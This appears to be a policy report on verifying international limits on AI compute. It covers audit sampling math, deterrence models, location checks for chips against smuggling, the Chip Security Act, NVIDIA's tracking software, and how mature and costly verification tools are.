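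An agreement could make leaving less attractive by reducing what a departing state can take with it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to open their AI industries to inspection. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains why the new American data centers would be in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could defend its machines there, so each would destroy its own if the deal collapsed, to keep the other from seizing them. However, both governments would have to place very valuable equipment beside a rival, and chips at a hidden site would survive.

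### What a random sample can show

The formula for auditing network records by random samples has a short derivation. Suppose that a share p of an operator's records is false. A check on one randomly chosen record then has a probability of 1 − p of missing the fraud. If the checks are independent, the probability that n of them all miss it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

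P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of records are false, checking 300 at random gives a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, of finding at least one false record. In general, a 95 percent chance requires roughly 3 / p checks, where p is the fraction of records that are false, so if 0.1 percent are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks.

The number of records doesn't appear in the formula. A random draw is just as likely to pick a false record when 100 out of 10,000 are false as when 100 million out of 10 billion are. So a verifier looking for the same percentage of false records can check the same number of records at a huge data center as at a modest one.

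A treaty usually limits an absolute amount of computing. A hundred H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in about two months. At a site with 10,000 chips, they would be 1 percent of the total, so 300 checks would probably expose them. At a site with a million chips, they would be 0.01 percent, and the verifier would need 30,000 checks. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* points out that ruling out a fixed amount of forbidden computing requires more precise verification as the world builds more chips.

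The formula also relies on several assumptions:

- The list of records is complete, so work that nobody recorded is outside the guarantee.
- The operator commits to every record before learning which ones the verifier will pick.
- The choice is truly random.
- Each record covers about the same amount of computing, or the verifier picks large ones more often. Otherwise an operator could put all its forbidden work into a few enormous records.
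- A check always recognizes a false record.

If a check recognizes a false record only with probability d, then p becomes p × d in the formula.

An inspection game is a theorist's model of the contest between a cheat and an inspector with limited resources. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a predictable inspector is easy to avoid. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a commercial example in which an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80 percent chance of noticing a fault in a control it examines. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32 percent per audit (0.8 × 8 / 20) and 68.6 percent over three annual audits. Better tests and better-aimed inspections would help more than extra auditors. A treaty would also need much more frequent audits, because a secret training run could finish within months.

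### When the risk of exposure deters

A verifier can deter cheating without making it impossible, as long as cheating isn't worth the risk. Shavit assumed a covert adversary, which cheats only if it can still appear to comply. The idea comes from cryptography, where *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) places it between two older assumptions, that participants follow the rules but may snoop and that they will do anything at all.

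Aumann and Lindell measure protection by a "deterrence factor", the minimum probability that the honest side detects an attempt to cheat. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to check it. If one copy is bad, the check has a one-in-two chance of finding it. With ten copies, the factor rises to nine in ten. A cheater who escapes detection may learn the other side's secrets.

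Cankaya applies the same reasoning to treaties. Let P be the probability of detection, C the cost of exposure and G the gain from cheating. Cheating doesn't pay if:

P × C > G

Suppose a secret training run would be worth $20 billion to a state, and exposure would cost it $50 billion in sanctions and lost trade. If the chance of detection is 60 percent, the expected cost is $30 billion and the state should comply. At 30 percent, the expected cost is $15 billion, so the state would expect to gain $5 billion by cheating.

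Even certain detection won't deter a state that expects to gain more from cheating than it would lose from the penalty. If the penalty is $50 billion, a state that expects to gain more than that still has reason to cheat. A government that believed superintelligence would give it lasting military dominance might value that at trillions of dollars.

Early detection is more useful than late detection because it can let rivals stop the project, in which case the cheating state loses the gain and also suffers the penalty. The state then compares its expected gain, (1 − P) × G, with its expected penalty, P × C. For a gain of $10 trillion and the same penalty, deterrence would still require a detection probability above 99.5 percent. No proposed system reaches that level against a state that has hidden its chips well, so a treaty would also need a much larger penalty or a way to make success less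 valuable.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes how much a state would gain by cheating. It treats superintelligence as so dangerous to everyone, including the state that builds it, that a rational government would choose not to build it if it had even slight trust that others wouldn't either. Strong enforcement would then be unnecessary. This argument holds only if leaders share that view of the danger, since a leader who expected to keep control of the system would still see a large gain in building it. It also requires some trust between states, which verification would still have to supply.

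### Six layers, and what they share

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters. The others rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each complete layer should be enough to verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to evade all six to cheat undetected.

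The human layers need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. But they also say it is unclear how well the human layers would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a project needs, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Other countries may also be unable to confirm intelligence findings.

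The sampling formula shows roughly why the number of accomplices matters. If each person has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 1,000 people has a 99 percent chance of being exposed that year, while one with 50 people has a 22 percent chance. A government could make everyone less likely to report it by choosing loyal staff or threatening their families. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful against large projects in countries where people can speak out or leave.

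*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 catalog of 28 mechanisms, treats covert projects and the supervision of declared organizations as separate problems. This is sensible because auditors can't interview the staff of a secret laboratory.

Suppose each of the six layers has a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation. This figure is invented, and low enough that no single layer would be reassuring on its own. If the layers are independent, the chance of escaping all six is 0.7^6, or about 12 percent, so inspectors have about an 88 percent chance of catching the violation.

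In practice, layers share weaknesses. One corrupt team of guards could expose all the hardware to tampering, and one small, loyal staff could defeat both interviews and whistleblower programs. Suppose that one flaw disables all three hardware layers in 30 percent of cases, and a separate flaw disables all three human layers in 30 percent of cases. If each layer still catches cheating 30 percent of the time overall, it must catch it 43 percent of the time when its group is working. The chance of escaping detection then rises from 12 percent, the figure for independent layers, to about 19 percent. If a single flaw disabled all six layers in 30 percent of cases, the chance would be 32 percent.

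Adding more checks of the same kind can't solve this. With two separate flaws, each 30 percent likely, the cheat escapes at least 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), however many sensors and interviews the verifier adds. The most useful new check is one that would still work if the others failed, such as a count of chips at the factory in a third country.

Cankaya also worries about rehearsal. A state that had practiced on copies of the monitoring system would cheat mainly in cases where several layers were likely to fail, so average detection rates would overstate its chance of being caught. Cankaya still sees an advantage for the defense, because the attacker has to defeat every layer at once on each attempt and stay hidden afterwards.

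### False alarms and convenient malfunctions

The 3,200 daily checks in Cankaya's example audit add up to almost 1.2 million a year. If an honest site fails one check in 1,000, it will produce about 1,170 false alarms a year. If it fails one in a million, it will produce about one.

Even at that low rate, a hundred honest data centers would produce about 117 false alarms a year. If one more site cheated and set off a single alarm, that alarm would be one of 118. A government that treated each alarm as proof would nearly always accuse an honest site. Clumsy cheating would be easier to recognize, because a site that falsified 1 percent of its records would fail about 32 checks every day.

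A state is harder to catch if it keeps its violations close to the normal failure rate. Suppose 0.1 percent of honest checks fail and the state falsifies another 0.1 percent of its records. A single failure no longer proves cheating, so the verifier has to show that the rate has doubled. Detecting this with 95 percent reliability, and a 1 percent risk of wrongly accusing an honest site, takes about 22,000 checks instead of 3,000. At 3,200 checks a day, the audit would take a week, which is manageable. If the excess were only a tenth as large, it would take more than a year.

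A state could also blame a failed check on faulty hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate of 100 to 1,000 silent errors per 10 million chip-hours implies roughly 900 to 9,000 a year at a site with 10,000 chips. Repeating the check can rule out a fault in the auditor's machine, but the mismatch will remain if the fault was in the original work, because the error is already in the record. The verifier would have to look for patterns across failed checks. Real faults should tend to be more common with particular chips, temperatures or software versions, whereas invented ones may be more common in the work that the state most wants to hide.

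Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheating state expects others to accept malfunction as an excuse. Overconfidence is also dangerous, and Cankaya cites the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system for common false alarms before relying on it, and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice.

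A host might refuse to cooperate partway through. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal as a violation itself and as presumptive evidence of a more serious one, as nuclear nonproliferation already does. A treaty could similarly cap the number of unexplained failures at each site. If a site exceeded the cap, the chips would have to stay off until the operator had repaired them. The verifier wouldn't need to prove intent, and an honest operator would lose some working time but wouldn't be accused of cheating.

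### How large a secret project could grow

The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* estimates how much of the world's AI compute a competent Chinese project would acquire if it began diverting chips a year before the deal, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 0.5 percent, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents by the time of the deal, with an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent. These figures do not account for later detection. The forecasters' intuitions differed widely, and they consider the estimate easy to improve.

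A secret project with 1.5 million H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would pass even 10^27 FLOP in about ten days. How dangerous that would be depends on the treaty. Under an agreement that halted AI development, the project might be able to overtake everyone else. Plan A lets monitored projects keep growing, so the secret project would face rivals with around 200 times as much hardware.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing Plan A, report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that states could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, whose author helped write the plan, is less confident. It puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at about 20 percent. It treats collapse as a bigger danger, citing a colleague's estimate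 that the deal has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. These estimates are judgments, notable mainly because the plan's own supporters put the risks so high.

### How long there is to respond

Finding a secret project is useful only if rivals still have time to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this as a game between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to pause, and each decides how much to spend on monitoring and whether to advance in secret. The agreement can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than that country gains from cooperating.

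Gan assumes that the supply of computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, so a state that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up faster. At the start of the pause, a follower advancing at full speed would need 12 months to reach the paused leader. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months. The agreement stops being worthwhile for at least one side when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

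| Assumption | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Base case | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |

The less time there is to find a project, the higher the monthly chance of discovery must be. If that chance is the same every month, it must be about 17 percent to give a 90 percent chance of finding the project within 12 months, and about 33 percent to do so within 5.7 months. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the base case.

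The durations in the table are all much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A. But the dates depend on invented national payoffs and on inputs that Gan took from a scenario, so their sensitivity to monitoring costs is more informative than the dates. Gan also leaves out the damage that intrusive inspections could do to a country's security, which would add to those costs. But growing chip stocks are the main limit on how long a treaty lasts, so one that also restricted chip production should last longer.

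The catch-up times are for a country working at full speed, which would be difficult to hide. A smaller project would be slower, but its speed would not fall in proportion to its size. In Gan's equations, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of computing power, so a secret laboratory with 1 percent of a country's chips could progress at a tenth of the country's full speed.

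## What export-control chip tracking shows about treaty verification

The detection rates in such calculations are mostly guesses, because no one has yet had to catch a violator of an AI treaty. The closest thing to a field trial is the US effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The US has restricted their export since 2022, but smugglers stand to make a lot of money and keep finding ways around the rules. US officials therefore want chips whose location can be verified, and a treaty verifier would too.

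### How many chips get through

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The highest proposed limit on training is 10^27 operations. If each chip was as fast as an H100 and ran at 40 percent of peak speed, together they could reach that limit in about a month with 8-bit numbers or two months with 16-bit numbers.

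Such estimates are uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models of the total, but it depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected. If the known schemes had moved 100,000 chips, for example, the total would be 200,000 with half of all smuggling undetected and a million with 90 percent undetected. This uncertainty is largely why the high end of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the low end.

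Feldgoise gives two reasons why smuggling is easy. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and anyone along the way can divert it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which more than 8,000 chips went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

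Business records may not show where chips ended up. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) summarizes internal documents, examined by Reuters, in which Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation, recorded $13.3 billion of contracts involving NVIDIA equipment in 2024 and 2025. The documents don't prove that the equipment reached China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A reliable location check could have shown whether the equipment was in China.

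### Timing a reply

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, as in attestation, and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

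d = 300 × t / 2 kilometers

The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways.

Suppose a company says its chip is in Johor, Malaysia, about 40 kilometers from a server in Singapore, and the chip's reply to that server takes 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometers of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 17.3 milliseconds, or at least 26 over optical fiber, where light is about a third slower. The chip could still be elsewhere in Malaysia or in Sumatra. Servers in other directions would narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

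Most errors make a chip look farther away than it is, because heavy traffic, a roundabout cable route, or slow signing can delay its reply. If a chip that really was in Johor took 20 milliseconds to reply, the server could only establish that it was within 3,000 kilometers. That range includes Shenzhen, so the chip would fail the check. But a smuggler can't use delays to make a chip look closer. Forwarding the server's message to a chip in China doesn't help either, because the reply would arrive too late.

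A verifier could get a more precise estimate by subtracting the usual delays, but then a smuggler with an unusually fast connection could make a chip appear closer than it is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Over fiber, that distance adds only a third of a millisecond to the reply time. Even without such corrections, it is hard to tell which side of a border a chip is on. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so a server there would need to receive a reply in under a millisecond to rule out a chip across the border.

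The check fails if someone copies the chip's private key. A smuggler could then put the key in an ordinary computer near the trusted server and send the chip to China. Researchers have already extracted such keys from Intel servers, so smugglers might be able to do the same with these chips. An attacker could also defeat the check by taking over the trusted server.

Disconnecting the chip is much easier. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage, or in a secure data center with no internet connection. If 1 percent of a million legally held chips failed to respond in a month, investigators would have 10,000 cases to look into. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, has very limited resources.

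### How CSET compared the methods

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed five ways to check a chip's location in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026): in-person inspection, inspection by mail, inspection by video, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, using information from the networks a chip connects to, and timing a chip's replies. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

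Only in-person inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the American think tank IAPS, finds that timed replies are much less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that had passed. In-person inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. CSET recommends using timed replies for most checks and adding a small number of inspections. The inspections are still useful because an inspector can find out why a chip has stopped replying.

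The simulation is good evidence about relative cost, but it can't show how many smugglers a system would deter. Feldgoise told Tavenner that this number was unknowable and that timed replies had serious limitations. The researchers expect location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. That goal is more modest than a treaty's. Catching half the smugglers would still help a regulator, but a treaty verifier that misses half the hidden chips may have missed the whole secret project.

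### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a law to require such checks since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The original bill would have required advanced chips to include a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties introduced their own version on May 15.

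The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. It would let the Commerce Department choose among mechanisms based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security. These include periodic audits at the customer's site, statements by companies and timed replies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares its deadlines with those of the original bill:

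| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic location checks on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Stronger mechanisms on chips | Required if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

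If the committee's version became law in December 2026, the basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as the end of 2030, though Commerce could act sooner.

Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced. A smuggler who knew when the auditors were coming could borrow chips to fill the racks. In a law journal note, Shao (2026) finds the bill's language ambiguous and its enforcement weak, and warns that the bill could harm American chipmakers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents them, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

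In July 2026, senators planned to add the Act and two other chip export bills to the annual defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Congress had not passed the Act by early December. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip export bills that committee members wanted in the defense package, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

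### NVIDIA between two governments

NVIDIA has had to reassure the US government that its chips aren't going to China, and the Chinese government that the US isn't using them to spy. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that NVIDIA had designed for China to comply with export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that NVIDIA already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Its announcement gave no technical evidence of a backdoor.

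NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and a few days later added that they neither had nor should have kill switches. Then, in mid-August, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts. The authorities chose shipments that they thought smugglers were likely to divert. The devices gave China another reason to be suspicious of American hardware, even though they were not backdoors in NVIDIA's chips.

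In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can use to monitor their chips. The company confirmed that the software could show which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could help prevent smuggling. This is consistent with NVIDIA's earlier denial of backdoors, because a backdoor gives someone else hidden access and customers run Fleet Intelligence themselves. But the software makes it harder to argue that location checks are infeasible.

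Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who has designed computer chips, had been making that point since at least 2025, when he told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in NVIDIA's chips. Independent experts agreed. In November 2026 he told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the Act's location requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes the interview. Foster said the company had put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's questions, so his account is the only evidence of what the company said.

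NVIDIA's public position changed soon afterwards. In October 2026 it had still called the diversion of American chips insignificant. On November 30 it announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls.

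The new requirement could become the largest test of location checks so far. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system uses information from servers and communication delays. The system covered just over 100,000 chips, roughly 1 percent of the world's stock, when NVIDIA announced the requirement, and the company gave no start date for it. Chips whose owners chose to use the software are a poor sample for measuring smuggling, because smugglers would have avoided it.

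### What a treaty could reuse

Timed replies would rely on the same physics under a treaty, and some of the records might also be useful. Rehman points out that the committee's version of the Act would let Commerce keep a register of the location and user of every advanced chip exported from the United States. Inspectors could use such a register to check states' declarations, but it would not include chips that Huawei made and used in China.

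Export-control data could also replace some of the guesses in treaty proposals. NVIDIA and BIS could publish how often chips that haven't been smuggled fail to respond, how long it takes to explain each failure, and how many of the alarms lead to smuggled chips. These figures would help negotiators estimate how many inspectors they need. But they would still understate the difficulty of verifying a treaty, since most smugglers have far fewer resources than an intelligence service trying to fake the responses.

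A treaty verifier would have more trouble finding somewhere to put the servers. The United States can use a server in Singapore to show that a chip is in Malaysia, but to show that a chip is in a particular Chinese data center, it would need a trusted server nearby, in China. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is about 1,350 kilometers from Seoul. If the server were in Seoul, even a fast reply of 15 milliseconds would show only that a chip was within 2,250 kilometers of Seoul, an area that includes Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

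The two states could agree to put a guarded server inside each declared data center, but inspectors who can guard a server there can also count the chips. Timed replies would then be most useful between inspections, to warn that a chip had moved or gone offline. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which neighboring systems regularly check that the others are still there. This shows that the systems are together, although someone could still move the whole group. It doesn't reveal exactly where they are, which might make it more acceptable at a military site.

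### Consent, use and trust

Export controls are one-sided. The United States sets the rules, an American company builds the tracking software, and China has no duty to help. Under a treaty, China would have agreed to the checks, so inspectors could visit a site if its chips stopped responding and treat a refusal as a violation. The 450,000 smuggled chips don't show how many a state could hide from treaty inspectors, because the smugglers had to deceive American officials but, as far as anyone knows, didn't have to hide the chips from inspectors inside China.

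The smuggling cases show how little a ban can achieve without such access. Smuggled chips would also complicate the first count under a treaty, because they may already be in China without appearing in any record the United States can check. China would have to declare them, perhaps in exchange for a promise not to punish the companies that bought them.

Knowing exactly where a chip is does not show how it is being used. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates the questions of where a chip is, who has access to it, and what they are doing with it. This distinction already matters for export controls. At the December hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using the internet to access advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).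 Those chips could pass every location check. Similarly, a chip that never left a declared data center could be used for months to train a forbidden model, so a treaty would still need network taps, training records or some other check on what the chips are used for.

Location mandates may also make a treaty harder to negotiate. CSIS, another American think tank, asks in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* whether they would preserve global trust in American technology. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This might satisfy a customer in Malaysia who worries about privacy, but probably not the Chinese government, because an American company would hold the data and have to report to the American government.

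Foster's next planned bill would prevent advanced chips from operating without a valid license. It would probably cause more alarm, because if the US government alone issued the licenses, it would have the remote shutdown power that worried the Chinese regulator in 2025.

A less threatening approach would be to let owners prove where their chips are. CNAS (2025) recommended software that would let an owner show that a chip was not in China. Under a treaty, both governments could publish the code, test it on their own chips, and use the same system to check each other. They would be more likely to agree on this if China had not first encountered the technology as a way to enforce American sanctions. China's regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20 less than three months after the Chip Security Act was introduced, before either chamber of Congress had voted on it.

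## How mature is the technology, and what would it cost?

Location checks already run on about 100,000 chips. Most other verification tools have not been tested outside a laboratory, and several are only proposals. A tool can pass through five stages: an idea, a simulation, a laboratory test, a pilot on working hardware, and a test in which outsiders attack it. The last stage matters most for a treaty, because a state that wanted to cheat would attack the tool too.

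The stages in the table are based on the best published evidence for each mechanism. The last column gives researchers' gradings. Amodo's gradings come from its Verification SitRep, a progress report on the field, as summarized in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*.

| Mechanism | Stage reached | Best evidence | Who graded it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
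| Inspecting declared sites | Routine for nuclear sites, untried for an AI treaty | Nuclear seals, cameras and visits | Barnett and colleagues: ready |
| Timed replies that locate a chip | Working hardware | NVIDIA's software, on chips whose owners chose it | CSET: meets all four of its criteria |
| Attestation by trusted execution environments | Outside attack, which succeeded | Forged reports from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA systems | None |
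| Meters and licenses in the chip | Idea | Existing counters, which users can reset | Ansari: requires research; Barnett and colleagues: low readiness |
| Guarantee processor beside the chip | Idea | Published designs | None |
| Taps on outside network links | Pilot under way | Similar devices at stock exchanges | Amodo, via Lucid Computing: secure installation not on track |
| Replaying inference | Laboratory test, pilot under way | Exact matches on NVIDIA chips | Amodo, via Lucid Computing: algorithms well advanced, server security not on track |
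| Memory wipes | Laboratory test | A hobby computer and speed tests on a server | None |
| Power readings from one chip | Laboratory test | Recordings with disguises by the same researchers | Ansari: near-term, alongside other signals |
| Power meter for a whole site | Simulation | Simulated training and inference | Ansari: deployable for coarse detection |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Laboratory test | Proofs for a 401-billion-parameter model | None |
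| Zero-knowledge proofs of whole training runs | Idea | A design and cost estimates | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues: three years from a proof of concept |

None of these mechanisms has yet survived a serious attack by outsiders. Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of maturity, but a high grade doesn't always mean that a mechanism would work against a state. The top level, "currently deployable", requires a working prototype or product, but not one that can resist a hostile owner. Software that recognizes AI training reaches that level because it was 95 percent accurate on ten kinds of model in cooperative data centers. Ansari lowers its grade to near-term if the operator disguises the work. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters and proof of training, are the least mature.

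The SitRep's ratings suggest that algorithms are no longer the main obstacle to replay. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo rates four other parts as not on track: securing the replay servers, reporting the results, confirming that engineers installed the taps correctly, and guarding and auditing the site. Attack tests of replay haven't started.

### Two pilots

Amodo is piloting a combination of network taps and DiFR, the statistical check on a model's answers, on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The pilot should show whether engineers can match recorded traffic to replayed answers on real equipment. A later version would need exact replay to provide stronger evidence.

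Amodo is also testing whether a glass splitter leaves enough light in a fiber for the link to work at data-center speeds. Cankaya expects the result to determine whether inspectors can tap a site's internal links quickly and cheaply, or should concentrate on its links to the outside.

Lucid Computing, a startup, is adding verification equipment to two servers at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Each server has eight H100s and will keep running the institute's normal work. The equipment has to support claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them, and which model they have loaded.

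A small control board starts before each server, checks the server's firmware and signs its power readings. The processors attest to the software and the model, while a programmable network card limits and measures traffic. Another device compares this evidence with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. Unlike Cankaya's design, the system doesn't keep a full copy of the traffic.

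The project will take 18 months. The institute will decide how to attack the system, and Lucid won't see the plan in advance. The attackers will try to replace firmware, forge attestations, fake power readings, hide network traffic and tamper with the machines. The two sides will agree on publication rules before testing begins and will publish the results even if the system fails.

Lucid Computing has set four targets:

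- estimate computing work from power use to within 10 percent of H100 benchmarks
- detect any unauthorized move of the chips
- detect network traffic above the approved limits
- fix every high-severity or critical vulnerability that the tests uncover

The first target would be too loose for a strict treaty, because ten percent of a site with 10,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, enough to exceed the lowest proposed training limit in about two weeks. The true error could also be much larger than on a benchmark, because Kimpson and colleagues found that an operator can choose work that uses unusually little energy. The claim about the loaded model also relies on attestation, which attackers have already forged elsewhere.

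Lucid acknowledges that its test site is "not a treaty-grade verification stack." The site has sixteen chips in two servers, far fewer than a frontier cluster, and nobody has worked out how to scale the system to 100,000 chips. The hardest parts are handling the number of devices in the data path and confirming that each is installed correctly. The system can't verify anything about undeclared chips, and it will measure and limit side channels but not eliminate them.

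Neither company's account of its pilot includes results yet, and neither pilot involves a rival government. One inspiration Amodo cites is the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. An AI version of that experiment, in which each country's engineers attacked the other's equipment, would provide much stronger evidence than a test in one friendly institute.

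### Why estimates range from weeks to eight years

Published timelines differ partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | Install a system built from existing parts | Weeks or months, as a goal |
| Petrie | Add basic licensing to chips, ideally through firmware | Within a year |
| Lucid Computing | Build and attack a system on 16 chips | 18 months |
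| Harack and colleagues | Make rules for data-center computing verifiable | Five years of serious effort |
| Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari | Develop on-chip mechanisms (18 months to four years), then wait for new chips to spread (four years) | 5.5 to 8 years |

At least half of the longest estimate is a four-year wait for enough of the new chips to enter use. A firmware update also works inside the chip but avoids that wait. Some equipment outside the chip needs new parts, such as taps for copper cables, which would take at least a year to reach production. The timeline therefore depends mainly on whether a mechanism needs new hardware, whether inside or outside the chip.

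New chips may become the majority in less than four years. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it tripled every year and all new chips had the necessary features, chips without them would provide only about 4 percent of total computing power after three years. But the old chips could still train a forbidden model. If a treaty also restricted chip production, they would remain a large share of the total for much longer.

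Cankaya's timeline of weeks or months is a design requirement, chosen because a treaty might need verification quickly. It doesn't include the time needed to finish the design. Nobody has built the gateway that removes hidden messages, and Cankaya lists power supply and secure installation as unsolved problems for the taps. A government that started this work only after a treaty was signed would probably miss the target by a year or more.

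Harack and colleagues estimate a longer timeline partly because they consider a harder verification problem. They assume that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that a treaty may cover secret military work. Verification for an agreement limited to civilian inference at large data centers could be ready sooner.

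### Pricing a large site

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The limit for taps alone is 5 percent. These figures are judgments about what companies and governments would accept. Nobody has published a measured price for a complete system, but component prices allow a rough estimate for part of it.

In the estimate for taps on outside links, Cankaya calculates that a pod of 256 chips would produce about 385,000 tokens a second, or 0.77 gigabits a second at 250 bytes per token, including formatting. A site with 200,000 chips has about 780 such pods, so its answers would take up around 600 gigabits a second.

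Real sites also carry file transfers and other traffic, so Cankaya multiplies the total by 100. Handling 60 terabits a second would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each:

150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1, a data center built from the same kind of pod, cost about $9.3 billion. The taps would add roughly 0.01 percent to that. The next table applies Cankaya's percentages for internal taps to the same price. It also doubles Cankaya and colleagues' estimate of the cost of storing a year's outside traffic for a site with 100,000 chips.

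| Equipment for 200,000 chips | Share of $9.3 billion | Total | Per AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps on outside links | 0.01% | $0.9 million | $4 |
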